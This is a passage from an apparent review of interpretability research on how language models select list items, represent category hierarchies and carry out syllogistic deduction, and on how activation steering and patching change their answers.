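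Some of the failures occurred because the query carried the position of the source prompt's answer along with the predicate. The model then sometimes named the item in the same position in the new list. In the example above, the cherry comes first in its list, so the model would wrongly name the binder. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that language models locate facts stated in a prompt by their order of mention, so this problem may be common. Sharma and colleagues reduced it by averaging the query over several versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions, which raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. The 0.863 already includes this correction.

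### Counting and yes-or-no questions

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Llama-70B needs filter heads to answer other questions about membership, such as how many vehicles a list contains or whether it contains a kitchen appliance. They disabled the heads by making them attend only to the marker at the start of the text. They chose a separate set of heads for each task and tested only questions that the model had answered correctly.

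| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

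The model needs filter heads to select an item. Filter heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so random heads are a weak control. Function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, are a better control because they are concentrated in similar layers. Disabling 79 function vector heads left accuracy on naming the matching item at 88.3%, so the damage from disabling filter heads comes mostly from losing their function rather than from their location in the model.

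Disabling the filter heads has almost no effect on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a list contains a kitchen appliance. These questions depend on the same relation between an item and its category, but the model evidently works it out through other components. Editing the filter heads could therefore make the model contradict itself. With the heads disabled, it would often fail to name the juicer when asked for the kitchen appliance, but would probably still say that the list contained one.

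The evidence for this is less direct than it appears from the table. The 21 heads were the best candidates the search could find for yes-or-no questions, but moving their queries had little effect on the answer even with the heads intact, so it is not surprising that the model can do without them. Disabling the 79 heads that select items and then asking yes-or-no questions would test more directly whether the two tasks share components.

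It is not known which components pick out the members of a set instead. Small models have heads that test for a different kind of membership, which is whether a word has already appeared in the text. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) identifies three of these heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 Small. But they match a word with an earlier copy of itself, which would not help a model recognise a juicer as a kitchen appliance.

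Counting falls between the two cases. Heads chosen for counting also partly work on selection tasks, but heads chosen for selection fail on counting, so counting probably uses some of the same heads along with other components. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studied counting in six open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and found that the count builds up across the positions of the items. Disabling heads at the final token would leave that process intact. A running count can't be the full explanation, though, because when the list comes before the question, the model processes the items before it has any information about which ones to count.

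The predicate does not always transfer, even between selection tasks. Queries from "find the first building" work well in other prompts that ask for the first matching item, but poorly in prompts that just ask for the matching item. The query seems to combine "is a building" with "first", so a researcher can't transfer one without the other.

### When the question comes first

In all the experiments so far, the list came before the question. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model has to represent the peach before it reaches the question about fruit. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result in that item's representation. Sharma and colleagues compare the two strategies to lazy and eager evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result either when it needs it or in advance.

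Llama-70B is 99.3% accurate whether or not the question comes first, so its accuracy doesn't reveal that it uses a different strategy for each order. The difference shows up in the query patch, where the causality score drops to almost zero in Llama-70B and to 0.055 in Gemma-27B when the question comes first in both the source and destination prompts.

Mixed pairs, in which one prompt puts the question first and the other puts it last, suggest why. In Gemma-27B, a query from a question-first prompt redirected only 19% of question-last prompts, so the query contains little of the predicate when the question comes first. A query from a question-last prompt redirected 41% of question-first prompts, about half its usual rate. The filter heads can therefore still affect the answer in question-first prompts, but whatever the model stored at the items can outweigh their effect.

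To test for these stored results, Sharma and colleagues replaced every item's representation with one from a neutral text that contained the same word but no question. This removes any stored result showing that the item matches. Llama-70B's accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. With about five items in a list, 46% is still well above chance, so the model probably doesn't rely only on stored results to find the answer.

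The most convincing experiment puts a mark on the wrong item. In Sharma and colleagues' example, the prompt asks for the vehicle and then lists a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. They replace the model's representation of "monkey" in every layer with its representation from a prompt that asked for an animal. They replace the representation of each other item with one from a prompt in which that item was a wrong answer. The representation of "watch", for instance, comes from a prompt that asked for furniture. If the model relies on stored marks, it should now answer "monkey", because only the monkey matched the question in the prompt its representation came from.

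The researchers combined this with a second patch. In one layer at a time, they overwrote the residual stream at the last two tokens with its value from a prompt that asked for the fruit in the same list. In early layers, those tokens hold little information from the list yet, so the second patch should have little effect, and the model did choose the monkey. In late layers, the patch carried over the finished answer to the other question, and the model chose the peach. When the question came after the list, inserting the mark made almost no difference. Gemma-27B gave similar results.

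The experiment tested a prediction of a specific wrong answer and the one format in which it would occur. However, it replaced each item's entire representation in every layer, so it shows that the mark exists but not which part of the representation holds it. A researcher would need that information to change only the mark.

It is also unclear whether models mark items for every kind of condition. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured how well a word's letters can be read from its internal representation in 16 models. Putting a question about the letters before the word changed the representation no more than replacing "The word" with "In the word" did. The study did not test whether models mark words as matches, but its results give no sign that models prepare for spelling questions the way Llama-70B prepares for category questions.

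### The same mechanism in images

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether queries and keys have the same separate roles in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Two of the four researchers had also worked on filter heads, so the study is not an independent replication.

The image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the question asks for the letter inside a given shape. For example, the source prompt might ask about the heart in one image and the target prompt about the star in another. The researchers arranged the letters so that each thing a patch might carry over would lead to a different answer. If moving the queries from source to target carries over the request, the model should give the letter inside the heart in the target image, which it did in 81.0% of cases. If moving the keys carries over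 the layout, the model should look for the star where it appears in the source image, which it did in 83.1%. If both are moved, the model should look where the heart appears in the source image, which it did in 95.0%. Patching random heads from the same layers almost never had these effects.

The same heads, without further selection, also worked on categories. When the panels held small drawings and the question asked for the letter next to the cat, the three rates were 82.1%, 97.5% and 99.9%.

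However, the models differ in where the match happens. In Llama-70B, the queries at the final token encode the predicate. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the match happens earlier, at the word "star" in the question, and other heads then carry the resulting location to the final token. Moving queries at the final token in Qwen3-VL-8B changes which panel the model reads but not which shape it searches for, so applying the Llama-70B method would give the wrong prediction. The Llama-70B search covered only the final token, so it could not have found heads that do the matching earlier in the prompt.

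Gandikota and colleagues also studied questions with several right answers, where the model has to list every matching panel. The model could track its progress as a count, as a set of finished panels, or as a position in the strip. To find out which, they took the model's state after it had listed the letters from panels 2 and 4, and inserted it into a run on another image with hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the model tracks a count, it would skip two hearts and continue with panel 3. If it tracks a set, it would treat only panels 2 and 4 as finished and continue with panel 1. If it tracks a position, it would treat everything up to panel 4 as finished and continue with panel 6.

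When patched at layer 20, the model continued with panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The same patch at layers 13 to 18 mostly led to panel 3, so the model first counts its answers and then works out a position. Predicting the effect of this edit requires knowing the layer as well as the token.

### What a forecast has to assume

When the question follows the list and asks for an item by its meaning, researchers can use filter heads to predict which item the model will name after the edit, but not how often the edit will succeed. The account gave no reason to expect success rates of 0.84 for professions and 0.50 for nationalities, although it correctly predicted that a reminder would help. The experiments also used short prompts from fixed templates and judged only the first token of the answer.

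Other tasks may have no equivalent of a movable predicate. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads for arithmetic, comparisons and dates in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Disabling the heads damaged the models' performance, and a simple classifier could read the requested task from their activations. But moving those activations into a prompt for a different task did not make the model carry out the original task. In Qwen2.5-7B, moving a head's activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.21. As a control, moving an activation from another subtraction prompt raised that log-probability by 1.34, so the increase was not specific to addition.

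Filter heads pass a stricter test, because moving their queries changes the model's top choice to an item that was the answer to neither prompt. The comparison is imperfect, since Quirke moved the heads' activations rather than their queries and had not shown that the method would detect any transferable computation in these heads. Still, the results show that researchers cannot assume they can redirect a task by moving the activations of the heads it depends on.

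There is little evidence about what else an edit to filter heads would change. The ablations measured only accuracy on list tasks, so they don't show what else the 79 heads do. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, by the operation it served. Almost every head mixed several operations. Excluding attention to tokens that absorb it by default, the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of the median head's attention. If filter heads are similar, a lasting change to their weights would affect much more than searches through lists.

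## Changing an item's place in a hierarchy while the model runs

Moving Tokyo from Japan to France while a model runs means changing the vector at "Tokyo" so that the model's outputs place Tokyo in Europe but still classify it as a city. Whether adding a single vector can do this depends on how the model's vectors represent a category and the categories above it.

### Categories at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what the vectors would have to look like for steering to change only the intended concept. Adding a vector for "animal" to the model's final vector should make animal words more likely without making mammal words more likely relative to bird words, or changing anything unrelated, such as whether the output is in English or French.

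The model computes each word's logit as the dot product of its final vector and a fixed vector for that word. Adding the animal vector to the final vector therefore raises a word's logit by the dot product of the animal vector and the word's vector. This increase must be the same for every animal word. If "dog" gained more than "eagle", adding the animal vector would also make mammals more likely relative to birds.

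A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose the vector for animal is (2, 0), for mammal (2, 1) and for bird (2, −1), with "dog" at the mammal vector and "eagle" at the bird vector. Adding the animal vector raises both logits by 4. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the animal vector. If mammal were at (3, 1) instead, "dog" would gain 6 and "eagle" only 4, and the right angle would be gone. In general,

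$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

In slides on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) list further right angles, including one between the step from a category to its child and the step from that child to a grandchild.

If a model's vector for "mammal" were the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it, an editor could change the refinement to turn a mammal into a bird and leave it an animal. Replacing "mammal" with "flower" would also replace "animal" with "plant", because each category's vector would include its parent's. Park and colleagues whitened the word vectors in Gemma and Llama 3, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then estimated vectors for more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by category, and found angles close to 90 degrees between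 the parent vectors and the refinements.

### The same angles without a hierarchy

Critics soon produced the same picture from categories of unrelated objects, and even from randomly generated word vectors. This is partly because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in the smaller Gemma model. Whitening pushes the vectors even closer to right angles.

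Nesting one list of words inside another has a similar effect. For example, a child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If the six word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each category's vector is the average of its words, then the dot product of parent and child is 1/6, as is the parent's dot product with itself. The step from parent to child is therefore exactly at right angles to the parent, even though the words in each category are unrelated.

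In a reply to the critics, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. Pairing each child with a random parent made the right angle disappear, but this shows little because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a child and a random parent are nearly at right angles, so the step from parent to child can't also be at right angles to the parent. If the child and parent vectors have equal length, the cosine between that step and the parent is about −0.71.

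A stricter baseline used different words to estimate the parent's and the child's vectors, which removes the effect of nesting. The right angles then disappeared for nonsense categories but remained for real ones. Words for mammals therefore share something with words for other animals that random words don't share with each other. Park also recalculated one of the critics' examples, about joy and sadness, and found a cosine of 0.68, where a right angle would give 0.

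The hierarchical structure in a model's word vectors may come simply from which words appear together in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, as "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". They constructed vectors from a formula in which the association between two words falls by about 70% with each extra step between them in the hierarchy. The largest differences between these vectors separate broad branches, such as animals and plants, and smaller differences separate birds from fish. The vector from a parent to its child is also nearly at right angles to the parent's vector, as in Gemma 2B.

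Any model that learns which words go together could therefore end up with this geometry, whether or not it uses the hierarchy to answer questions. Park and colleagues' proofs also apply only to the last layer, where the model has almost finished computing its answer, and their method needs categories with single-token words. To move Tiberias to another country, a researcher has to intervene at an earlier layer, on a name that may span several tokens, and then check the model's answers.

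### Finding the direction for a parent

Sakata and colleagues' method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, changes an item's place in a hierarchy in the model's intermediate layers. It builds on linear relational embeddings, which use a linear map to approximate how the model gets from one item to a related one. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) inverted such maps to obtain a direction for each concept, such as "located in France". On Llama-2 7B, steering with these directions made the new answer more likely than the old one in 78% of cases, averaged over many kinds of relation. Sakata and colleagues extended this approach to whole hierarchies, with a separate map for each level of each domain.

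The first step is to fit the map from child to parent. In the context "Tokyo is part of", the model's layers turn a vector at "Tokyo" into one for "Japan" by a complicated non-linear computation. Near any given child vector, a linear formula approximates this computation:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the child's vector at its last token, and $o$ is the parent's vector, averaged over the parent's tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, $s$ comes from layer 12 and $o$ from layer 21. The matrix $W$ gives how much each number in $o$ changes in response to a small change in each number in $s$. Sakata and colleagues compute this matrix for eight examples and average the results.

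The second step inverts the map to find what in a child's vector leads to a given parent. An ordinary inverse would be unstable, because if $W$ shrinks some direction to a thousandth of its length, the inverse stretches it a thousandfold, along with any error in the estimate. The method therefore inverts only the strongest directions of $W$, 160 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, which gives a low-rank pseudo-inverse, $W^{\dagger}$.

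The third step applies this inverse to the parent's vector in several examples, averages the results and scales the average to length 1:

$$\tilde{v}_{\text{Japan}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} W^{\dagger}(o_n - b), \qquad v_{\text{Japan}} = \frac{\tilde{v}_{\text{Japan}}}{\lVert \tilde{v}_{\text{Japan}} \rVert}$$

The sum runs over $N$ examples whose parent is Japan. The resulting direction stands for "part of Japan" in the space of the children's vectors, so a researcher can add it directly to a child's vector.

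Finally, the researcher puts these directions into the steering formula given earlier for Paris, which subtracts the old parent's direction and adds the new one's in every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strength $\beta$ is 0.085. If the two directions are at right angles, the vector added in each layer is about 12% as long as the vector it changes.

### Reading a parent and changing it

Sakata and colleagues tested each set of directions in two ways. For decoding, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's vector and checked whether that parent was correct. For steering, they checked whether the edit made the new parent more probable than the old one. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For example, they fitted the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Each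 cell of the table gives the decoding score, then the steering score.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.53 |
| Persons | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.67 | 0.93 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.28 |
| Organisations | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.60 | 0.85 / 0.58 |
| Organisms | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.89 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.12 |
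| Research topics | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.24 |
| Average | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.35 |

Random directions of the same length almost never worked. In Llama 3.1 8B they scored 0.0014, compared with 0.56 for the fitted directions. The inverse map also matters. In the same model, using the average vector of a parent's children as the parent's direction gave a steering score of 0.16, and using directions from a standard linear classifier gave 0.35.

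The steering score is a lenient measure because the new parent only has to outrank the old one. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, where the new parent shared all its ancestors with the old one, Sakata and colleagues ranked the new parent among all the available answers. It ranked first in 31% of cases after the edit, up from 1% before.

In every model, the average decoding score is well above the steering score. The gap is widest for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where the method identifies the correct parent in 76% of cases but changes the answer in only 12%. So a researcher who can read the parent from the model's vectors can't assume that changing the same directions will change the answer.

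One possible reason is timing. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering only layers 1 to 10 scored 0.40, while steering only layers 12 to 21 scored 0.04. The method reads the parent from the child's vector at layer 12, so the vector still encodes the parent there. But by then the model has probably moved the information it uses to other token positions, so editing the child's vector comes too late.

Steering scores also depend heavily on the form of the question. The scores in the table come from multiple-choice questions. When the prompt instead listed statements such as "Osaka is part of Japan" and left the last one for the model to complete, Llama 3.1 8B's average steering score rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and Qwen3 8B's from 0.47 to 0.72. Decoding improved by only a few points. Low steering scores are therefore partly due to the multiple-choice format, and a forecast for one format may be wrong for another.

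Training a model to follow instructions also weakened steering more than decoding. On a shared set of questions, the steering score fell from 0.50 for the original Llama 3.1 8B to 0.43 for the instruction-following version, while the decoding score fell from 0.76 to 0.71. The difference is modest, but most people use the instruction-following versions.

Directions also lose much of their effect outside the domain they came from. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and used it in another, decoding often still worked, but steering became much weaker and almost never succeeded for some pairs of domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for all domains and levels scored 0.66 for decoding and 0.36 for steering. Using one map per domain, shared across levels, recovered most of the loss, scoring 0.72 for decoding and 0.51 for steering. The comparison slightly favours the separate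 maps, because the shared ones were fitted partly on relations the model had got wrong. Still, the domain seems to matter much more than the level, so a map fitted on cities and countries may help with countries and regions, but not with animals.

Even within a domain, a direction can affect items it isn't meant for. Sakata and colleagues applied each edit to an item from a third category. For example, they took the vector that moves a city from France to Germany and added it to a city in neither country. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made 21% of previously correct answers wrong. A researcher can avoid this while the model runs by steering only the chosen item, but making the same change permanent could damage answers about other items.

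### Editing the parent and asking about the ancestors

If the model represents a hierarchy coherently, changing an item's parent should also change its ancestors, but only where the old and new branches differ. Sakata and colleagues tested this by steering only the direct parent and then asking about each level in a separate prompt, with examples showing which level they meant. Whether ancestors change accordingly is also a question for lasting edits to a model's weights.

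For the town of Tiberias, they subtracted the direction for Israel and added the one for Morocco. No direction for a region or continent was involved. The hierarchy gives a prediction for each question:

| Question about Tiberias | Original answer | Predicted answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Israel | Morocco |
| Region | Western Asia | Northern Africa |
| Continent | Asia | Africa |

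In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted answer scored higher than the original at all three levels, so the researchers could predict the edit's effects from the hierarchy alone.

However, the experiment included no questions about facts outside the hierarchy, such as Tiberias's location on the Sea of Galilee, so it doesn't show that the edit changed only the town's country, region and continent.

The full test on places used 361 items in Llama 3.1 8B and three kinds of edit. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should change only the country. Moving Salman Pak, a town in Iraq, to Singapore should change the country and region but not the continent. Moving Tokyo to France should change all three. In the table, "change" means the new answer should rank above the old one, and "stay" means the original answer should still rank above all others.

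| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 0.42 (change) | 0.85 (stay) | 0.85 (stay) |
| In another region of the same continent | 0.32 (change) | 0.55 (change) | 0.85 (stay) |
| On another continent | 0.30 (change) | 0.56 (change) | 0.63 (change) |

The edit preserves 85% of the answers that should stay the same and changes 30% to 63% of those that should change. An edit that did nothing would also preserve most answers, and steering with the average vectors of a parent's children, which changes far fewer answers, preserves slightly more of those that should stay the same (86% to 87%). The changed answers are better evidence that the edit works, because without any edit the new answer rarely beat the old one, and did so in at most 23% of cases for any combination of model, domain and level.

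Edits that succeed as completely as the one for Tiberias must be fairly uncommon. When the new country is on another continent, the model's answer for the country changes for only 30% of places, so all three answers can be right for at most 30%. The true share may be much lower, because the averages don't show whether the three answers changed for the same places.

When an edit fails, the model usually keeps its old answer. Across all five domains, 2,635 of the 4,035 answers that should have changed in Llama 3.1 8B did not change as intended, and in 86% of these failures the top answer was the same before and after the edit. Edits worked slightly more often when the item and its new parent were well known, judging by visits to their Wikipedia pages (correlation 0.22).

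### Why the continent changes more often than the country

In the last row of the table, the continent changes about twice as often as the country, although the edit targets only the country. This is hard to explain if the model works through the hierarchy one step at a time, first selecting a country and then looking up its continent, because the continent should then change only when the country does.

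After the edits, the new continent was more likely than the old one for 63% of the places, but the new country was more likely than the old one for only 30%. So for at least 33% of the places, the new continent beat the old one while the new country did not. If Tokyo were one of these places and the edit was meant to move it to France, the model would, by these comparisons, put Tokyo in both Japan and Europe. The model might instead have moved Tokyo to Spain, which would put it in Europe without making France more likely than Japan. But this probably accounts for few cases, since most failed edits leave the top answer unchanged.

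A simple explanation is that the model reads the country, the region and the continent separately from the vector at "Tokyo". The direction for France may include a component shared by all European countries, much as the mammal vector includes the animal vector in Park and colleagues' geometry. Subtracting Japan's direction and adding France's would then replace Asia with Europe directly. Shifting a city to another continent may also be easier than outweighing its strong association with one country.

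Stepwise processing is still possible in a weaker form. The edit might leave the model's internal representation of the country somewhere between Japan and France. Later layers could turn this mixture into "Europe" even though "Japan" remained the most likely country. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change spreads step by step, and their experiment can't show whether it does. An interchange intervention on the country representation could show this, if the researcher also recorded all three answers for each place.

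The mismatch is even greater in Qwen3 14B. Sakata and colleagues tried to move 50 organisms to a new parent with a different grandparent, for example from a group of mammals to a group of birds. The parent changed for only one organism, but the grandparent changed for 40. When the new parent had the same grandparent as the old one, the parent changed for 41 of the same 50. Places show a similar drop: the country changed 50% of the time when the new country was in the same region, but 2% of the time when it was on another continent. It isn't clear why distance matters so much, but a forecast based on short moves would badly overestimate how often long ones succeed.

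## Deduction from premises stated in the prompt

To make a model place Tokyo in France, a researcher replaces a relation that the model has stored. The relations in a syllogism are only in the prompt, so the researcher has to change the procedure that leads from the premises to the conclusion. Several of the circuits that researchers have traced are simpler than the logic they approximate.

### Ruling out the middle term

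Kim and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B, the middle term that links the premises. GPT-2 Medium did so in 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing between the two letters.

The circuit first promotes the wrong answer. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and copy whatever came after it. The prompt ends with "A are", and B follows those words in the first premise, so induction heads in layers 9 to 12 raise the score of B.

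Meanwhile, induction heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that B has appeared twice. This information reaches a head in layer 11 that works at the position of C. The head attends to the second B and lowers B's score. Kim and colleagues calculated the head's effect from its weights for all 26 letters and found that attending to a letter strongly reduced that letter's score. Later heads carry information from the position of C to the end of the prompt, and the model's preference shifts from B to C.

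The circuit therefore corrects an error rather than applying the rule that whatever is true of every B is true of every A. If so, a model without the layer-11 head should fall back on B instead of choosing a letter at random. Kim and colleagues' ablations are directionally consistent with this prediction. Disabling the circuit's heads lowered the score of C relative to B, and keeping only those heads restored the full model's preference. But the lower relative score doesn't show whether the model now repeats the first premise or has merely lost its preference for C.

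The prompts also contain only three letters, so a model that rules out B has few alternatives to C. Adding an irrelevant premise, such as "All D are E", would help show whether the circuit selects the right letter or only rejects a wrong one.

### Other syllogisms and other models

The circuit remained necessary and sufficient when Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, or "all A are" with "each A is". They then tested all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever their terms refer to. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60%, which use only "all" and "some".

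The circuit was never sufficient for the ten forms that contain "no" or "not". Given "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are", GPT-2 Medium gave C a higher probability than B in only 4% of cases. Guessing would do far better, so the model must strongly favor B here, as it would if the early copying went uncorrected.

Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern of suppression, although Kim and colleagues picked the suppressing head in each model by hand. In two small Qwen2.5 models, the suppression happens at the last token instead of at the position of C, so a patch copied from GPT-2 would target the wrong place. The pattern also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Llama-3.2-1B got every syllogism with letters right, while Pythia-1B got 30% right.

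### How world knowledge gets in

The circuit was still necessary when the premises used words instead of letters. It was sufficient when the premises were true but not when they were false, as in "all people are blond", which suggests that other heads contribute the model's stored information about people.

Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the subject of each syllogism. In "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are", replacing "men" throughout should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". The change made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but it lowered the logit difference by 0.66 on average when they were words. The effect with words also varied greatly between syllogisms (standard deviation 1.27), and a forecast based on letters would miss this variation.

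Larger models also confuse whether a conclusion follows from its premises with whether it is true. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether syllogisms were valid. Qwen2.5-32B correctly identified every valid syllogism with a true conclusion, but only 61% of valid syllogisms with a false one, such as "some dogs are cats".

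To find out why, they computed a direction for validity by subtracting the model's average activation when it answered "invalid" from its average when it answered "valid". They computed a direction for truth in the same way, from single statements that the model judged true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two unrelated concepts. Adding or subtracting the truth direction in late layers reversed many of the models' judgments of validity. Someone who steered a model to accept a statement as true could therefore also change which arguments it accepts as valid.

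Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding a vector for the difference between judging validity and judging truth. They measured the bias as the gap in accuracy between problems where plausibility favours the right verdict and those where it favours the wrong one. In Qwen2.5-32B, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 7, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

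Both figures can be correct only if the vector also made some right answers wrong. Accuracy must have fallen from 99% to roughly 86% on the problems where plausibility helps, and risen from 64% to roughly 79% on the others. The bias changed as predicted, but measuring only the bias would have missed the drop in accuracy on the problems where plausibility helps.

A single vector applies the same change to every problem. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains small networks to calculate a separate change for each input. For example, they map the model's activation for "All flowers need water" to one for "All X need Y".

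It may also be hard to change a larger model's verdict by editing only a few positions. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a learned prefix in front of the prompt changed three models' verdicts on syllogisms. Restoring the original activations at every token of the prompt, in a late layer, undid 74% to 82% of the change. Restoring them only at the syllogism's statements undid almost none of it. Restoring them only at the token where the model answers had a moderate effect in Qwen3-8B and almost none in the other two.

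### Finding the rule, then the fact

The circuit in *A Implies B* does more than reject a wrong letter, because the first word of the proof depends on finding the right rule and the right fact. In the problem described earlier, with the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", suppose that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model should begin its proof with "A is true" if it is asked about C, and with "D is true" if it is asked about E.

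In Gemma-2-9B, 13 attention heads perform most of this deduction, and they fall into four groups. Rule-locating heads act at the letter the question asks about and attend to the rule that ends in that letter. Mover heads carry the result to the last token of the prompt. At that token, fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts, and decision heads attend to the letter that the model should write.

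To test the circuit, the researchers gave the model the question about C but fixed every attention head outside the circuit, from the question onwards, at its value from the question about E. In the table, 1 means the model favours A over D as strongly as it normally would, and −1 means it favours D over A equally strongly. The lower rows show the results of also fixing one group of heads in the circuit at their values from the question about E.

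| Heads that respond to the question about C | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Fixing the rule-locating heads makes the model answer the other question almost as firmly as if someone had asked it. The fact-processing heads matter less, perhaps because the remaining heads still carry some information about the facts.

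The 94% covers only the part of the computation that depends on the question. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so the model's representations of the rules and facts stay intact. The researchers also let the MLP outputs change during the intervention. They did not trace how the earlier layers prepare the rules and facts for these heads.

The roles of the heads also change with model size. In Gemma-2-27B, some fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the decision heads, and a few additional heads attend to the words "and" and "or". Disabling the decision heads might therefore do less damage in the larger model than the results for Gemma-2-9B suggest.

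### Decisions in written reasoning

Both studies examined a single word of output. Nguyen and colleagues studied five models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, as they wrote out chains of deductions. At each step, the model lists the known facts, chooses one or two of them as premises, names a rule and writes down what follows. The models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to stop choosing premises, and choosing a rule.

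For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same length and layout but different correct choices. To change the choice of premise, they replaced one of the facts. To change the choice of rule, they moved one rule's content to another number, so that the model should cite rule 2, for example, instead of rule 3.

Testing the decision to stop required a subtler change to the prompt. In one pair, the clean prompt contains the rule "If B then E", so no further premises are needed after B and the model should end its list there. In the corrupted prompt, the only usable rule is "If B, R then E", so the model should go on to choose R.

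The researchers then patched heads at the token just before the decision. Across the models, restoring the most important 3% or so of heads for a decision (30 in Llama-3.1-8B) recovered nearly all of the effect for choosing a premise or a rule, and about 60% to 85% for stopping. Corrupting the same heads in a clean run largely prevented the right choice. The researchers measured these effects on problems they had not used to select the heads, and the results held for two wordings closer to ordinary English, although both kept the same sequence of steps.

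The heads that read the facts and rules are in earlier layers, and the reading is spread much more widely across heads. Restoring the top 30 recovered considerably less of the effect, and corrupting them did less damage, probably because other heads carry the same information. The exception was the heads that read the premise the model had just chosen. It should therefore be easier to change which rule a model applies than to change how it interprets a rule.

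### The format survives and the reasoning fails

Nguyen and colleagues next disabled the leading heads for all three decisions together, again about 3% of the total. They tested the effect on their own problems and two existing benchmarks. ProntoQA asks true-or-false questions about invented categories, such as whether Rex is large if every zumpus is large. ProofWriter questions have three possible answers. The table gives accuracy after the ablation, followed by the share of outputs in which every line still fit the required template.

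| Model | Researchers' problems | ProofWriter | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% / 90% | 33% / 94% | 0% / 100% |
| phi-4 | 0% / 100% | 41% / 100% | 35% / 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.3% / 100% | 34% / 44% | 0.4% / 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% / 9% | 33% / 1% | 0% / 3% |

On the researchers' own problems, accuracy is the share of correct steps, which was about 50% for the intact Llama model and 65% for Qwen3-8B. On the benchmarks, it is the share of correct final answers, and guessing would score 33% on ProofWriter and 50% on ProntoQA. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced accuracy much less.

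Llama-3.1-8B and phi-4 kept the format of their reasoning almost perfectly even though the content failed, so checking the format alone would not have revealed the damage. In one ProntoQA problem, phi-4 had to start from the fact that Rex is a jompus. It cited the rules in numerical order whether or not they applied, invented categories that were not in the prompt, and concluded that Rex was a numpus. It still added Rex's false categories to its list of known facts, as the template required.

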